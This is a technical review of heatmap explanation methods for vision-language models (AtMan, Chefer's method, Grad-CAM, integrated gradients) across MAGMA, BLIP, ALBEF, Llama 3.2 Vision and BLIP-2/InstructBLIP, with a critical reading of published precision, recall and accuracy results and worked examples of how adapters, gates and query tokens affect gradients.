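The paper calls the precision score "mean average precision", but it is unrelated to the AP of DETR's masks. Recall here is the average heat on the object divided by the highest heat anywhere in the picture, so a single outlier can lower it sharply. If 56 of 100 tokens lie on the object and have a heat of 1, while the rest have none, both scores are 100 per cent. If one token outside the object then gets a heat of 10, precision falls to 85 per cent and recall to 10 per cent.

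| MAGMA-6B, OpenImages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 65.5 | 15.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.5 | 10.7 |
| Gradient times input | 59.1 | 10.8 |
| Chefer's method | 58.3 | 11.7 |

Grad-CAM had the lowest precision, 55.2. The marked objects cover 56 per cent of the picture on average, so an uninformative heatmap with the same heat everywhere has a mean precision of 56 (and a recall of 100). Chefer's method beats this baseline by 2.3 points, integrated gradients by 4.5 and AtMan by 9.5, while Grad-CAM falls slightly below it. By this measure, the gradient heatmaps on MAGMA are poor, and AtMan's are better but still not good.

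A large part of AtMan's lead seems to come from the similarity step. In a chart in the first preprint by Deiseroth and colleagues, AtMan's precision on OpenImages across different settings never exceeds 0.59 without the step, which is about where the gradient methods are now. With the step, it reaches 0.65. The chart is for a slightly earlier version of the method, but Deiseroth and colleagues also call the step crucial for the scores in the final paper. None of the gradient methods had an equivalent, although adding up the heat of similar tokens would be an easy way to build one. Deiseroth and colleagues also chose AtMan's two settings on a random sample of OpenImages, the collection they then used for the test, and didn't tune the other methods.

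The gradient scores also depend heavily on where the backward pass stops. In the table above, it stops at the image tokens, where they enter the language model. When Deiseroth and colleagues continued it through the image encoder to the pixels, precision fell to 46.1 for integrated gradients and to 38.0 for gradient times input, far below the blank map. Recall dropped to 0.3 and 0.2. With either stopping point, the pass goes through every adapter, so adapters can't explain the precision losses of 14 and 21 points. Both losses are much larger than the 7.2-point gap between Chefer's method and AtMan.

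That 7.2-point gap was 15.6 points in the first preprint, where Chefer's method had a precision of 49.9 on MAGMA-6B and AtMan had the same 65.5. If the model was the same both times, as its name suggests, more than half of the original gap came from how the method was run or scored. The gap also depends on the task. In a preliminary test on 10,000 GQA questions about relations between objects, integrated gradients had a precision of 33.3 on MAGMA and AtMan had 52.4. This gap was 19 points instead of 5 with the same adapters, although integrated gradients had slightly better recall (27.0 against 24.3).

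### Adapters, the causal mask and the mix of image and text

In the main text, Deiseroth and colleagues write that it is unclear how far adapters change the flow of information in the language model, and that this "may be a reason" for the weak gradient results. The appendix instead discusses visible artefacts in the heatmaps from Chefer's method, mostly at the edges of the picture, and names the adapters "or the multi-modal AR nature itself" as a possible cause. AR stands for autoregressive, meaning that the model writes one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. Deiseroth and colleagues say they did not investigate how Chefer's method should take the adapters into account.

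Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the causal mask might obscure the results of gradient methods. This mask is part of every autoregressive language model and stops a token from attending to any token after it. MAGMA combines adapters, the mask, and a mix of image and text, so we can't separate these explanations using its scores alone.

Deiseroth and colleagues also conclude from AtMan's success that information stays bound to each token's position in the sequence as the model processes it. This is true of the adapters regardless of how well AtMan performs, because an adapter has no access to other positions. But it is doubtful for the model as a whole, since attention moves content between positions, and some of their own heatmaps suggest that content accumulates at the edges.

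### What an adapter does to the gradient

An adapter adds a correction to the token's vector $h$, and its ReLUs switch parts of that correction on or off. With the scaling factor $\lambda$ now part of $W^{up}$, the adapter's Jacobian, the table of all derivatives of its output with respect to $h$, is

$$J = I + W^{up} D\,W^{down},$$

where $D$ marks the active ReLUs. If the gradient $g$ arrives from the layers above, the adapter passes down

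$$J^{\top} g = g + (W^{down})^{\top} D\,(W^{up})^{\top} g .$$

The first part is the incoming gradient, and the second is a correction restricted to the directions that $W^{down}$ responds to. The adapter's middle layer has fewer dimensions than the token, so the gradient always passes through unchanged in some directions.

An adapter can't move heat from one position to another in the heatmap. Automatic differentiation, the software that carries out the backward pass, handles an adapter like any other layer, so the gradients are correct. If adapters make a plain gradient heatmap worse, it must be because a correct gradient is a bad guide to how the output would change if the content were removed.

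A token with two components is enough to show how this can happen. Let the adapter have a single middle unit and compute

$$h_1' = h_1 - 3\,\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \qquad h_2' = h_2,$$

and let the model's score be $F = h_1'$. At $h = (0.99,\ 1)$ the unit is off, the score is 0.99 and the gradient is $(1,\ 0)$. At $h = (1.01,\ 1)$ the unit is on, the score is 0.98 and the gradient is $(-2,\ 3)$. The score has hardly moved, but the slope for $h_1$ has changed sign.

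At the second point, gradient times input gives $h_1$ a contribution of −2.02, which implies that it counts against the answer. But setting $h_1$ to zero would lower the score from 0.98 to 0, so a method that measures the effect of removing $h_1$ would get the sign right. Integrated gradients would get it wrong, at least with a baseline of zeros, because the unit stays on along the whole path from the baseline to the input and the result is again −2.02.

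The flip is visible on a heatmap only if the two components hold content from different patches. If both hold content from the same patch, the program adds −2.02 and 3, and the patch gets 0.98, close to its earlier 0.99. But earlier attention layers may have filled $h_1$ from patch A and $h_2$ from patch B. Then a change in the input that made no difference to the answer moves A from 0.99 to −2.02 and B from 0 to 3.

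So an adapter can cause the kind of error that Deiseroth and colleagues suspected. However, an ordinary feed-forward layer with its residual connection has the form $h' = h + W_2\,\varphi(W_1 h)$, and it could replace the adapter in this example without changing any of the numbers. (In many language models $\varphi$ is a smooth curve instead of a ReLU, so its slope changes over a short stretch rather than at one point.) Every layer of GPT-J already contains such a feed-forward layer, whose middle layer is wider than the token, whereas the adapter's is narrower. Adapters therefore add units that switch to a network that already has many. To be the main cause of the low scores, the adapter units would have to switch more often than the feed-forward units or have more influence on the answer, and Deiseroth and colleagues measured neither.

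### Which version of Chefer's method?

The calculation above applies to plain gradients. The CVPR version of Chefer's method also needs a hand-written backward rule for the adapter, but the ICCV version doesn't, so it matters which version ran on MAGMA.

Deiseroth and colleagues cite the CVPR paper by Chefer and colleagues for the method they tested, and they describe it as a combination of gradients and relevance propagation. Two details suggest they may have used the ICCV rule instead. *Generic Attention-model Explainability* (2022), a note on the website of Mayukh Deb, one of AtMan's lead authors, works through the calculation for CLIP with the ICCV rule. Deiseroth and colleagues also minimized the memory use of Chefer's method by switching off gradients for everything except the attention tensors, which fits the ICCV rule because it needs only the attention maps and their gradients. The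 README of their published code lists "Chefer" for both MAGMA and BLIP without naming a version.

If the experiment used the CVPR version of Chefer's method, a missing or unsuitable rule for adapters could have distorted the heatmaps even though the gradients were right. That would be a true adapter effect, but one that could be fixed in the method's code. The ICCV version has no such rule. A faulty rule also could not explain the results for integrated gradients and gradient times input, which use no propagation rules. Their precision on MAGMA is within about two points of that of Chefer's method.

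### From MAGMA to BLIP

BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, has no adapters. One transformer encodes the picture, another encodes the question, and a third writes the answer, with cross-attention passing information between them. Deiseroth and colleagues ran both AtMan and Chefer's method on BLIP, but only on the image encoder. For Chefer's method, the gradients traveled back from the answer through the cross-attention, but the program built its relevance table from the encoder's self-attention maps alone. It never used the rules that Chefer and colleagues had written for cross-attention. The experiment can therefore show whether gradients are still usable after passing through cross-attention, but not whether the rules for tracing relevance through it work on BLIP. Other researchers have read Grad-CAM maps directly from BLIP's cross-attention.

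| OpenImages | MAGMA-6B | BLIP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, Chefer's method | 58.3 | 59.7 | +1.4 |
| Precision, AtMan | 65.5 | 64.6 | −0.9 |
| AtMan's lead in precision | 7.2 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Recall, Chefer's method | 11.7 | 20.2 | +8.5 |
| Recall, AtMan | 15.7 | 26.4 | +10.7 |
| AtMan's lead in recall | 4.0 | 6.2 | +2.2 |

Deiseroth and colleagues point out that Chefer's method scores better on BLIP than on MAGMA. The large improvement is in recall, and AtMan, which uses no gradients, gained even more recall. Whatever raised recall on BLIP helped both methods, so the improvement in Chefer's method is weak evidence for the adapter explanation.

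If adapters harmed gradients in particular, switching from MAGMA to BLIP, which has no adapters, should help Chefer's gradient-based method more than AtMan. Chefer's method did gain 2.3 points more in precision, but AtMan's lead in recall grew by almost the same amount. That lead grew mostly because both recall scores are higher on BLIP. Chefer's method had 75 per cent of AtMan's recall on MAGMA and 77 per cent on BLIP. The MAGMA figure is somewhat uncertain, since the first preprint and a passage in the appendix of the final paper both give AtMan's recall as 13.7 instead of 15.7. With 13.7, the share falls from 85 per cent on MAGMA to 77 per cent on BLIP, which means the gradient method's relative recall is worse without adapters.

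The remaining difference is 2.3 points of precision. AtMan's precision varies by nearly as much between MAGMA models of different sizes, all of which have adapters: it is 65.5 with 6 billion parameters, 64.8 with 13 billion and 63.6 with 30 billion. BLIP differs from MAGMA in much more than size. It has a different image encoder and different training data, and the methods worked on the image encoder of one model and the language model of the other. A 2.3-point difference between two such models is therefore weak evidence about any one part of them.

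### Text questions and a doubt about the model

Deiseroth and colleagues also compared the methods on text alone, using SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages in which people have marked the words that contain the answer. The passages average 153 tokens, and the marked answers average 3.4 tokens.

| SQuAD | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 93.4 |
| Chefer's method | 72.7 | 96.6 |
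| Gradient times input | 51.7 | 91.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 87.1 |

According to the final paper, the model was GPT-J, the language model inside MAGMA, without adapters. Chefer's method is only 1 point behind AtMan in precision here, compared with 7.2 points on MAGMA's pictures, and it is ahead in recall. This experiment removed both the adapters and the pictures, so the smaller gap doesn't by itself show that adapters make Chefer's method worse. The switch to text could also narrow the gap, because an answer in a text often occurs only once, in a few words, so AtMan's similarity step has less to contribute than it has with a panda spread over twenty patches.

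Results for the simpler gradient methods also undermine the argument. Gradient times input trails AtMan by 22 points on GPT-J and 6.4 on MAGMA, and integrated gradients trails it by 24.2 points on GPT-J and 5 on MAGMA. By the same reasoning, adapters would improve these two methods, which is implausible. Part of the contrast comes from the scale, because a blank map gets a precision of only about 2 on SQuAD, which leaves more room to fall behind. Even so, both methods perform poorly on GPT-J, a language model with no connector.

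The model used for SQuAD may have had adapters after all. In their first preprint, Deiseroth and colleagues report the same eight scores but say that they ran the experiments on MAGMA-6B unless stated otherwise, and they name no other model for SQuAD. If that is correct, Chefer's method scored within a point of AtMan even though its gradients passed through every adapter, which is evidence against the adapter explanation. If the final paper is correct instead, we can conclude very little from the SQuAD scores, because two things changed at once.

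### Heat at the edges of the picture

Patches of heat along the border of the picture, where there is often nothing to see, led to the remark in the appendix. Deiseroth and colleagues report that AtMan often produces similar but less severe artefacts. Without the similarity step, AtMan often highlighted a token at the edge and only occasionally the object. They took this as a sign that information collects near the edges as it passes through the layers. With the step, the effect disappeared in the pictures they show.

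They saw something similar with attention rollout, which also uses no gradients. Its heatmaps concentrated on the last two image tokens, and it reached a precision of 43.6 and a recall of 1.3. The scores rose when they left out the last token. They suspected the causal mask, plausibly, because in MAGMA's language model the first image token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and the 144th to all of them. Only the tokens near the end can gather content from the whole picture, so text tokens may attend to the last one for a summary of it. If the tokens enter row by row, that token corresponds to the bottom right corner.

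If the model uses the last tokens in this way, heat in the corner is faithful, and the localisation score wrongly penalises it. The heat misleads only readers who assume that the corner token still represents the corner of the photograph. Two methods that don't use gradients show the same pattern as Chefer's method, so the cause probably lies in how the transformer stores information rather than in the backward pass. Transformers that only classify images, with no adapters or text, also develop tokens that attract far more attention than their patches warrant.

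The mask could also explain the jump in recall on BLIP. BLIP's image encoder has no causal mask, so every patch, not only the last, can attend to the whole image. Since recall divides by the hottest point, fewer hot corner tokens would raise it for both AtMan and Chefer's method, and it did rise for both. Deiseroth and colleagues didn't test this, and the two models differ in too many other ways for the scores to confirm it.

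A cleaner test would train MAGMA twice from the same encoder and the same GPT-J, once with adapters and once with only the projector, and then run every method on both models. A test without new training could use existing weights, such as the MAGMA model in Aleph Alpha's *magma-research* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For each image token, it would compare the change in loss predicted by the gradient with the actual change when the token is damped. It would also count how many units in the adapters and in the feed-forward layers switch on or off when the token is damped. If the prediction fails mainly where adapter units switch, the suspicion about adapters was right.

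## ALBEF, BLIP and Llama 3.2 Vision: gradients read at the cross-attention layers

When Deiseroth and colleagues ran Chefer's method on BLIP, the gradient travelled back through the cross-attention and into the image encoder before the program drew a heatmap. A program can instead draw the heatmap from the cross-attention map, which already links each text token to each image token, without sending the gradient into the image encoder. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, consider this map the clearest source of image relevance in a cross-attention layer, because everything the layer computes afterwards belongs to the text tokens.

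### Two heatmaps from one model

In *Align before Fuse*, Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) drew heatmaps at two places in ALBEF. The model has a twelve-layer image encoder, a six-layer text encoder and a six-layer multimodal encoder, where text tokens draw on image tokens through cross-attention. It gives two scores for how well an image and a text match.

The contrastive score compares the image and text before the multimodal encoder combines them. It is the dot product $s = a^{\top} t$ of two 256-number vectors, where $a$ comes from the image encoder's classification token and $t$ from the text encoder's. The matching score comes from the end of the multimodal encoder, where a small classifier estimates the probability that the image and text belong together.

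For the contrastive heatmap, the program takes the weights $A_i$ with which the classification token attends to each patch $i$ in the last layer of the image encoder. It multiplies each weight by its slope,

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_i} = t^{\top}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial A_i},$$

and averages over the heads. The image encoder never receives the text, so the weights $A_i$ are the same for every phrase. Only the vector $t$ can make the heatmap for "green shirt" differ from the heatmap for "man with head down".

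For the matching heatmap, the program uses the third layer of the multimodal encoder and averages over all heads and text tokens. The attention weights in this layer themselves depend on the phrase. The matching gradient also passes back along the text tokens through layers six, five and four, while the contrastive gradient passes through only part of one encoder layer.

Li and colleagues tested both heatmaps on RefCOCO+, a collection of photographs with phrases that each refer to one object. They fine-tuned ALBEF on the photographs and phrases, without any boxes. They then used each heatmap to rank boxes proposed by a separate detector. Accuracy is the percentage of phrases for which the top-ranked box was the right one.

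| Grad-CAM on ALBEF | Validation | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder, contrastive score | 51.58 | 60.09 | 40.19 |
| Cross-attention, matching score | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 |

The cross-attention heatmap is 5.8 to 6.9 points better than the image-encoder heatmap. Both come from the same trained model, so differences in training data or image size can't explain the gap, as they could between MAGMA and BLIP. But the two heatmaps use gradients of different scores, as well as gradients read at different layers. Li and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the layer, which would require also reading the matching score's gradient in the image encoder.

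They also chose the layers differently. They used the third cross-attention layer because it was the most accurate of the six on the validation set, but they report only the last layer of the image encoder. The gap is nearly as large on the test sets, so the third layer's success isn't specific to the validation set. An earlier encoder layer might still have beaten the last one. They also report no score for cross-attention weights without gradients, so the whole advantage could come from attention that already depends on the phrase.

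A second check used ALBEF's question-answering version and 1,374 questions about pictures. For each question, people had uncovered parts of a blurred picture until they could answer. The rank correlation between the heatmaps and the uncovered regions was 0.205, which Li and colleagues call high, although perfect agreement would be 1. Like the box test, this measures whether the heatmaps highlight the places where people would look.

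### Choosing image regions with BLIP

BLIP has a matching network similar to ALBEF's, with twelve layers of cross-attention. Tiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play VQA*, used its heatmaps to decide which parts of a picture to describe. With $A_{ji}^{(h)}$ for the weight with which text token $j$ attends to patch $i$ in head $h$, and $s$ for the matching score, the relevance of a patch is

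$$\text{rel}(i) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j}\sum_{h}\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ji}^{(h)}}\Big)\,A_{ji}^{(h)} .$$

Tiong and colleagues call this a variation of Grad-CAM. Attention weights are never negative, so it gives the same result as computing Chefer's $\bar A$ for one layer and summing its rows. It leaves out the accumulation across layers, so it ignores the other eleven cross-attention layers and doesn't trace the image tokens back through the encoder. It also differs from the Grad-CAM that did badly on LXMERT and VisualBERT, because it uses a separate gradient for each attention weight instead of a single weight for each head.

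The program computes each patch's relevance in the eighth layer and samples 20 patches at random, favouring those with high relevance. BLIP's captioning network describes only these patches, and the program repeats the sampling and captioning until it has 100 captions. A text-only language model then answers the question from the captions.

| Accuracy with 100 captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
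| Patches chosen by relevance | 62.1 | 34.1 | 42.3 |
| Patches chosen at random | 58.4 | 32.4 | 40.4 |
| All patches | 58.6 | 31.9 | 39.8 |

The heatmaps clearly contain useful information, since patches chosen with them beat random patches on all three sets of questions. *From Images to Textual Prompts* (2022) reuses the technique for the same purpose. The gains show that the highlighted patches helped two other networks, but not that the matching network itself relied on them. Tiong and colleagues also didn't try choosing patches by plain attention, which would have shown what the gradient adds.

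*Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* (2023) compared Grad-CAM with plain cross-attention on RefCOCO+ and found that Grad-CAM in the matching network linked words to the right objects much more accurately. Grad-CAM worked best at layer 7, which is Tiong's eighth layer if the count starts at zero.

The gradient also changes how much of the image the map covers. *Emergent Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation from Off-the-shelf Vision-Language Models* (Luo, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2023) used BLIP to outline objects and found that plain cross-attention covered too much of the picture. Multiplying it by the gradient left too little, for example only the head of an elephant. To correct this, the researchers blanked out the ten highest-scoring patches, ran the model again and added the new map to the old one, repeating the process for three rounds.

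The narrow map may still be the faithful one if BLIP can recognise an elephant from its head alone. Luo and colleagues also found that the choice of layer and attention head drastically changes the results. They searched for a good combination, using CLIP to judge the masks, and settled on the eighth layer and tenth head. Good results from one chosen layer are therefore weak evidence about BLIP's other cross-attention layers.

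### Interventions on BLIP's attention heads

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) directly tested which of BLIP's cross-attention heads influence its answers. They used pairs of similar pictures, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, with a question that offers both animals as answers. They ran BLIP on the goat picture but replaced one head's output at the word "puppy" with that head's output from the puppy picture. If the answer moved towards "puppy", the head carried information that affects the answer. They repeated the test with pictures of facial expressions and of objects in different states.

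Three heads stood out across the tasks, and Golovanevsky and colleagues examined their attention maps. Counting layers and heads from zero, head 0 in layer 3 connects a word with the patches that show the object. Head 3 in layer 5 mostly gives little weight to the object and a lot to a few uninformative patches that attract heavy attention throughout the network. Head 11 in layer 0 takes weight away from those patches and spreads it evenly over the rest.

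Averaging such heads without gradients would blur the object that the first head picks out. Gradients can help separate the heads. However, if attention to an uninformative patch raises the score, the heatmap highlights that patch, and a reader could mistake it for visual evidence.

The layer whose heatmaps locate objects best may not be the one that most affects the answer. The three heads are in layers 0, 3 and 5 of BLIP's question-answering version, while heatmaps from the matching network locate objects best around layer 7. The two networks were trained differently, so this mismatch isn't proof. Golovanevsky and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads, not the contributions of individual patches, and didn't test any heatmaps.

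LLaVA-1.5, which has no cross-attention, behaves differently. Its most important self-attention heads mainly reduce the weight on uninformative patches and don't link the answer to the object. This supports the idea that cross-attention is a better place to draw a heatmap, although the finding is about attention maps, not the quality of the gradients.

### Following the gradient back to the pixels

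*Using Visual Cropping to Enhance Fine-Detail Question Answering of BLIP-Family Models* (Zhang, Chhikara and colleagues, 2023) computes gradients all the way back to the pixels to help BLIP and BLIP-2 answer questions about small details. The method computes the loss for the model's own answer and the gradient of that loss at every pixel. It then crops the image to the region with the strongest gradients and asks the model the question again.

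The raw gradients needed a lot of cleaning first. For each pixel, the program adds up the positive gradients of the three colour channels. It discards the highest and lowest 1 per cent and repeatedly keeps only the values above the mean. Next, it masks out smooth areas of the picture and keeps fine detail such as letters. It pools the rest into 16-by-16-pixel patches, draws a box around the largest connected group and enlarges the box.

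Keeping only positive slopes is an odd choice for pixels. A positive slope means that brightening the pixel makes the answer less likely. This will tend to select the letters on a sign with dark letters, but the background between them on a sign with white letters. The pooling probably hides most of the difference, since letters and background usually share patches.

Zhang and colleagues used 500 questions about text in pictures (VQA-text), 109 questions that both models had answered wrongly but might get right with a cropped image (VQA-hard), and 1,001 randomly chosen questions.

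| Accuracy | VQA-text | VQA-hard | VQA-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, whole picture | 27.34 | 44.36 | 83.53 |
| BLIP, gradient crop | 24.80 | 48.90 | 67.61 |
| BLIP, human crop | 30.68 | 55.14 | |
| BLIP-2, whole picture | 27.76 | 33.60 | 60.98 |
| BLIP-2, gradient crop | 37.12 | 40.64 | 59.83 |
| BLIP-2, gradient crop and whole picture | 43.04 | 41.47 | 65.57 |
| BLIP-2, human crop | 57.26 | 41.83 | |

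The crops help BLIP-2, especially when combined with the whole picture. They help BLIP, which had been fine-tuned on ordinary photographs and questions, only on VQA-hard. Even a human crop adds 3 points to BLIP's accuracy on text, so the drop with gradient crops is partly due to BLIP's weakness with cropped pictures. The paper describes the method as using BLIP's gradients and reports only one set of boxes, so the crops for BLIP-2 may also come from BLIP's gradients.

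The overlap between the automatic boxes and boxes drawn by people measures the heatmaps more directly. On VQA-text, the gradient boxes overlapped by 16 per cent, and none of the four methods without gradients exceeded 6.3 per cent. On VQA-hard, the gradient boxes overlapped by 26 per cent and the best alternative by 23 per cent. Gradients help to find text, but an overlap of 16 per cent is still poor.

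Some of the improvement comes from the mask for fine detail, which is computed from the picture alone. Without it, BLIP-2's accuracy with the crop and the whole picture fell from 43.04 to 34.34 on one set of questions and from 41.47 to 34.40 on another. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which set is which. If the main results are right, the second is VQA-hard, where BLIP-2 scores 33.60 with the whole picture alone. Nearly all of the gain on that set would then depend on the mask. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the mask without gradients.

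Pixel gradients also did badly on MAGMA, so they seem to need help whether or not the model has cross-attention.

### What a gate does to the heatmap

ALBEF and BLIP add the output of their cross-attention at full strength, whereas Flamingo first multiplies it by the gate $\tanh(g)$. Let $C_l$ be the output of the cross-attention in layer $l$ before the gate, and $h'_l$ the text tokens after the layer. Every such layer uses the same image tokens, so the gradient for image token $v_j$ is a sum over the layers:

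$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial v_j} = \sum_l \tanh(g_l)\left(\frac{\partial C_l}{\partial v_j}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial h'_l}.$$

Before training, every gate is zero, so the heatmap is blank. This is correct, because removing any patch would not change the score. Training can still open the gates, since the score's slope with respect to $g_l$ is generally not zero.

Within one layer, a small gate shrinks the gradient for all patches by the same factor. For example, a gate of 0.01 turns gradients of 3, 1 and 0 into 0.03, 0.01 and 0. The heatmaps with and without the gate look identical once each is divided by its highest value.

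When gradient maps are added across layers, the gates affect which patch scores highest. Suppose one layer gives two patches gradients of 0.6 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. If the layers' gates are 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sums are 0.55 and 0.25, so the first patch scores higher. Swapping the gates gives 0.15 and 0.65, so the second patch scores higher. Rescaling each layer's map before adding them loses this weighting.

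Plain attention maps never include the gate's effect, because the model computes the attention weights before it applies the gate. Gradients include this effect automatically, and so does Chefer's method, which uses gradients.

A small gate can even make the gradient better at predicting the effect of removing the image contribution. Suppose a single text value is $h = 1$, the cross-attention adds $\varepsilon$ to it, and the score is the square of the result. Removing the image contribution lowers the score by $(1+\varepsilon)^2 - 1$, while the gradient predicts a drop of $2(1+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the true drop is 1.25 and the prediction is 1.5, or 20 per cent too high. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the error is only about 2 per cent, because the slope changes less over a smaller step. The gate doesn't correct the other source of error, which is that the softmax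 inside the cross-attention redistributes weight when a patch is removed.

### Attention patterns in Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision uses cross-attention layers inspired by Flamingo's. They receive between 1,601 and 6,404 image tokens, depending on the picture, compared with the 64 that Flamingo's resampler outputs. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined the attention maps of the 11-billion-parameter version and found that a small group of image tokens attracted most of the attention. These tokens were largely the same for all text tokens, and the pattern hardly changed from one cross-attention layer to the next.

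Lee and colleagues used this to save memory. After the first cross-attention layer, their program keeps only the image tokens that receive the most attention in at least one head. With about 41 per cent of the tokens left, the score on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about pictures, fell only from 72.6 to 71.4. Keeping a random half of the tokens gave 67.0, but keeping every second token gave 71.8. On MME, a more demanding test, selecting tokens by attention scored 1669, keeping every second token scored 1628, and the full model scored 1686.

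Discarding the image tokens that get little attention therefore does limited damage, but much of the picture is redundant. The result also doesn't show that attention explains a particular answer. If the same image tokens get high attention whatever the text token, plain attention heatmaps for two different questions about a picture will look much alike. Gradients could distinguish the questions, but Lee and colleagues didn't compute any, and there seems to be no published test of whether gradient heatmaps are faithful on Llama 3.2 Vision.

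## BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP: image patches compressed into query tokens

Each image token in Llama 3.2 Vision corresponds to one place in the picture, so a cross-attention map can be overlaid directly on the picture. This isn't possible with the 32 query tokens of BLIP-2 or with those of InstructBLIP, a later, instruction-tuned version.

### How the Q-Former builds its tokens

In both models, the Q-Former's 32 query vectors are part of the trained weights, so every picture starts from the same 32. Twelve blocks then change them. In each block, the queries first exchange content through self-attention. In every other block, they also collect content from the picture through cross-attention. Query $k$ computes a weight $a_{kp}$ for every patch $p$ and adds the weighted contents to its own vector:

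$$q_k \leftarrow q_k + \sum_p a_{kp}\,W_V v_p , \qquad \sum_p a_{kp} = 1 .$$

Each of the twelve heads computes its own attention weights. A feed-forward layer then processes each query separately. The encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid, and the 256 patches are compressed into 32 tokens, the same number as for a larger grid.

Li and colleagues initialized the Q-Former with weights from BERT, a text model, except for the cross-attention layers, which started with random weights. They trained it first on pictures with captions and then while it was connected to a frozen language model. Both stages reward the queries for collecting whatever helps match or predict the text, but not for keeping to one part of the picture. In InstructBLIP the question also enters the Q-Former, so the queries can collect different content for different questions.

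### A heatmap with two factors

To draw a heatmap, a program needs two sets of weights. The first, $w_k$, is the attention that the language model pays to query token $k$ when it writes the answer. The second is the query's attention to the patches, $a_{kp}$. The heat on patch $p$ adds up the routes through all the queries:

$$H(p) = \sum_k w_k\,a_{kp} .$$

With a projector, token $k$ comes from patch $k$ alone. The second factor is then the identity matrix, and $H(p)$ is simply $w_p$.

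Suppose there are two queries and four patches, and the answer gives weight 0.9 to query 1 and 0.1 to query 2. Query 1 puts 0.25 of its attention on each patch, and query 2 has attention weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Patch 1 then gets $0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.265$, and the full map is (0.265, 0.265, 0.235, 0.235). This map is almost flat even though the program found the right query.

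Whether a flat map is wrong depends on what the patches contain. Let $x_p$ be the evidence for the answer in patch $p$, keep the attention weights fixed, and let the score be $F = \sum_k w_k \sum_p a_{kp}\,x_p$. If every patch holds evidence of 1, removing a patch lowers the score by exactly that patch's value in the map, so the flat map is faithful. If patch 2 holds evidence of 4 and the others hold none, the whole score of 1.06 comes from patch 2, but the attention map doesn't change. Gradient times input is right in both cases because it multiplies each patch's slope by $x_p$.

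A real Q-Former is harder to trace because query 1 can pass content to query 2 between two cross-attention layers. Multiplying one attention map from the connector by one from the language model misses this transfer. *DeCo* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore builds each factor from all the layers, using the rules of Chefer's method, and then multiplies the two factors. A gradient at the pixels doesn't need this step, because the chain rule adds up all the routes through the queries.

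### Three heatmaps for cropping pictures

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of heatmap on LLaVA-1.5, which has a projector, and InstructBLIP. Some of the researchers had previously used BLIP's pixel gradients to crop pictures. Both models use the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna as their language model. To help them answer questions about small details, the program uses a heatmap to choose a region, enlarges it and gives the model the crop along with the whole picture.

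The first heatmap, relative attention, uses no gradients. The program computes the two-factor map for the question and again for the instruction "Write a general description of the image", then divides the question map by the description map. A patch with heat 0.20 in both maps gets a value of 1, while a patch with 0.01 for the description and 0.03 for the question gets 3. This reduces the weight of patches that attract attention whatever the question.

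For the second, gradient-weighted attention, the program weights both factors by their gradients, as Chefer's method does, before multiplying them. The gradients are those of the log-probability of the answer's first token. With a resampler, this counts the importance of a query twice. In the small model above, the slope of $F$ with respect to $w_k$ is $u_k = \sum_p a_{kp}x_p$, and the slope with respect to $a_{kp}$ is $w_k x_p$. The product gives

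$$\sum_k w_k^2\,u_k\,a_{kp}\,x_p \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_k w_k\,a_{kp}\,x_p .$$

If $u_k$ is the same for both queries, query 1 counts 81 times as much as query 2, although its real influence is only 9 times as large. With a projector, the second factor is the identity, so the problem doesn't arise.

The third heatmap shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, taken over the three colour channels. Only this map goes through a filter that removes areas without edges, such as blue sky.

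The table gives accuracy in per cent. TextVQA has 5,000 questions about text in pictures, V* has 191 about details in very large pictures, and POPE has questions about whether an object is present. The objects in A-OKVQA and VQAv2 are mostly large.

| | TextVQA | V* | POPE | A-OKVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no crop | 47.80 | 42.41 | 85.27 | 59.01 | 75.57 |
| Relative attention | 55.17 | 62.30 | 87.25 | 60.66 | 76.51 |
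| Gradient-weighted attention | 56.06 | 57.07 | 87.03 | 59.94 | 76.06 |
| Pixel gradients | 51.67 | 46.07 | 86.06 | 59.92 | 75.94 |
| InstructBLIP, no crop | 33.48 | 35.60 | 84.89 | 60.06 | 76.25 |
| Relative attention | 45.44 | 42.41 | 86.64 | 61.28 | 76.84 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 45.71 | 37.70 | 86.99 | 61.77 | 76.08 |
| Pixel gradients | 42.23 | 37.17 | 86.84 | 61.60 | 76.71 |

On GQA, both attention methods raised each model's score by less than a point. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, InstructBLIP scored 9.20 without a crop, 9.95 with relative attention, 10.81 with gradient-weighted attention and 8.99 with pixel gradients.

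On TextVQA, pixel gradients trail gradient-weighted attention by 3.5 points on InstructBLIP, compared with 4.4 on LLaVA-1.5. On POPE and A-OKVQA, pixel gradients are the second best of the three methods on InstructBLIP and the weakest on LLaVA-1.5, although these differences are small. If passing through the Q-Former ruined gradients, pixel gradients should fall further behind on InstructBLIP than on LLaVA-1.5.

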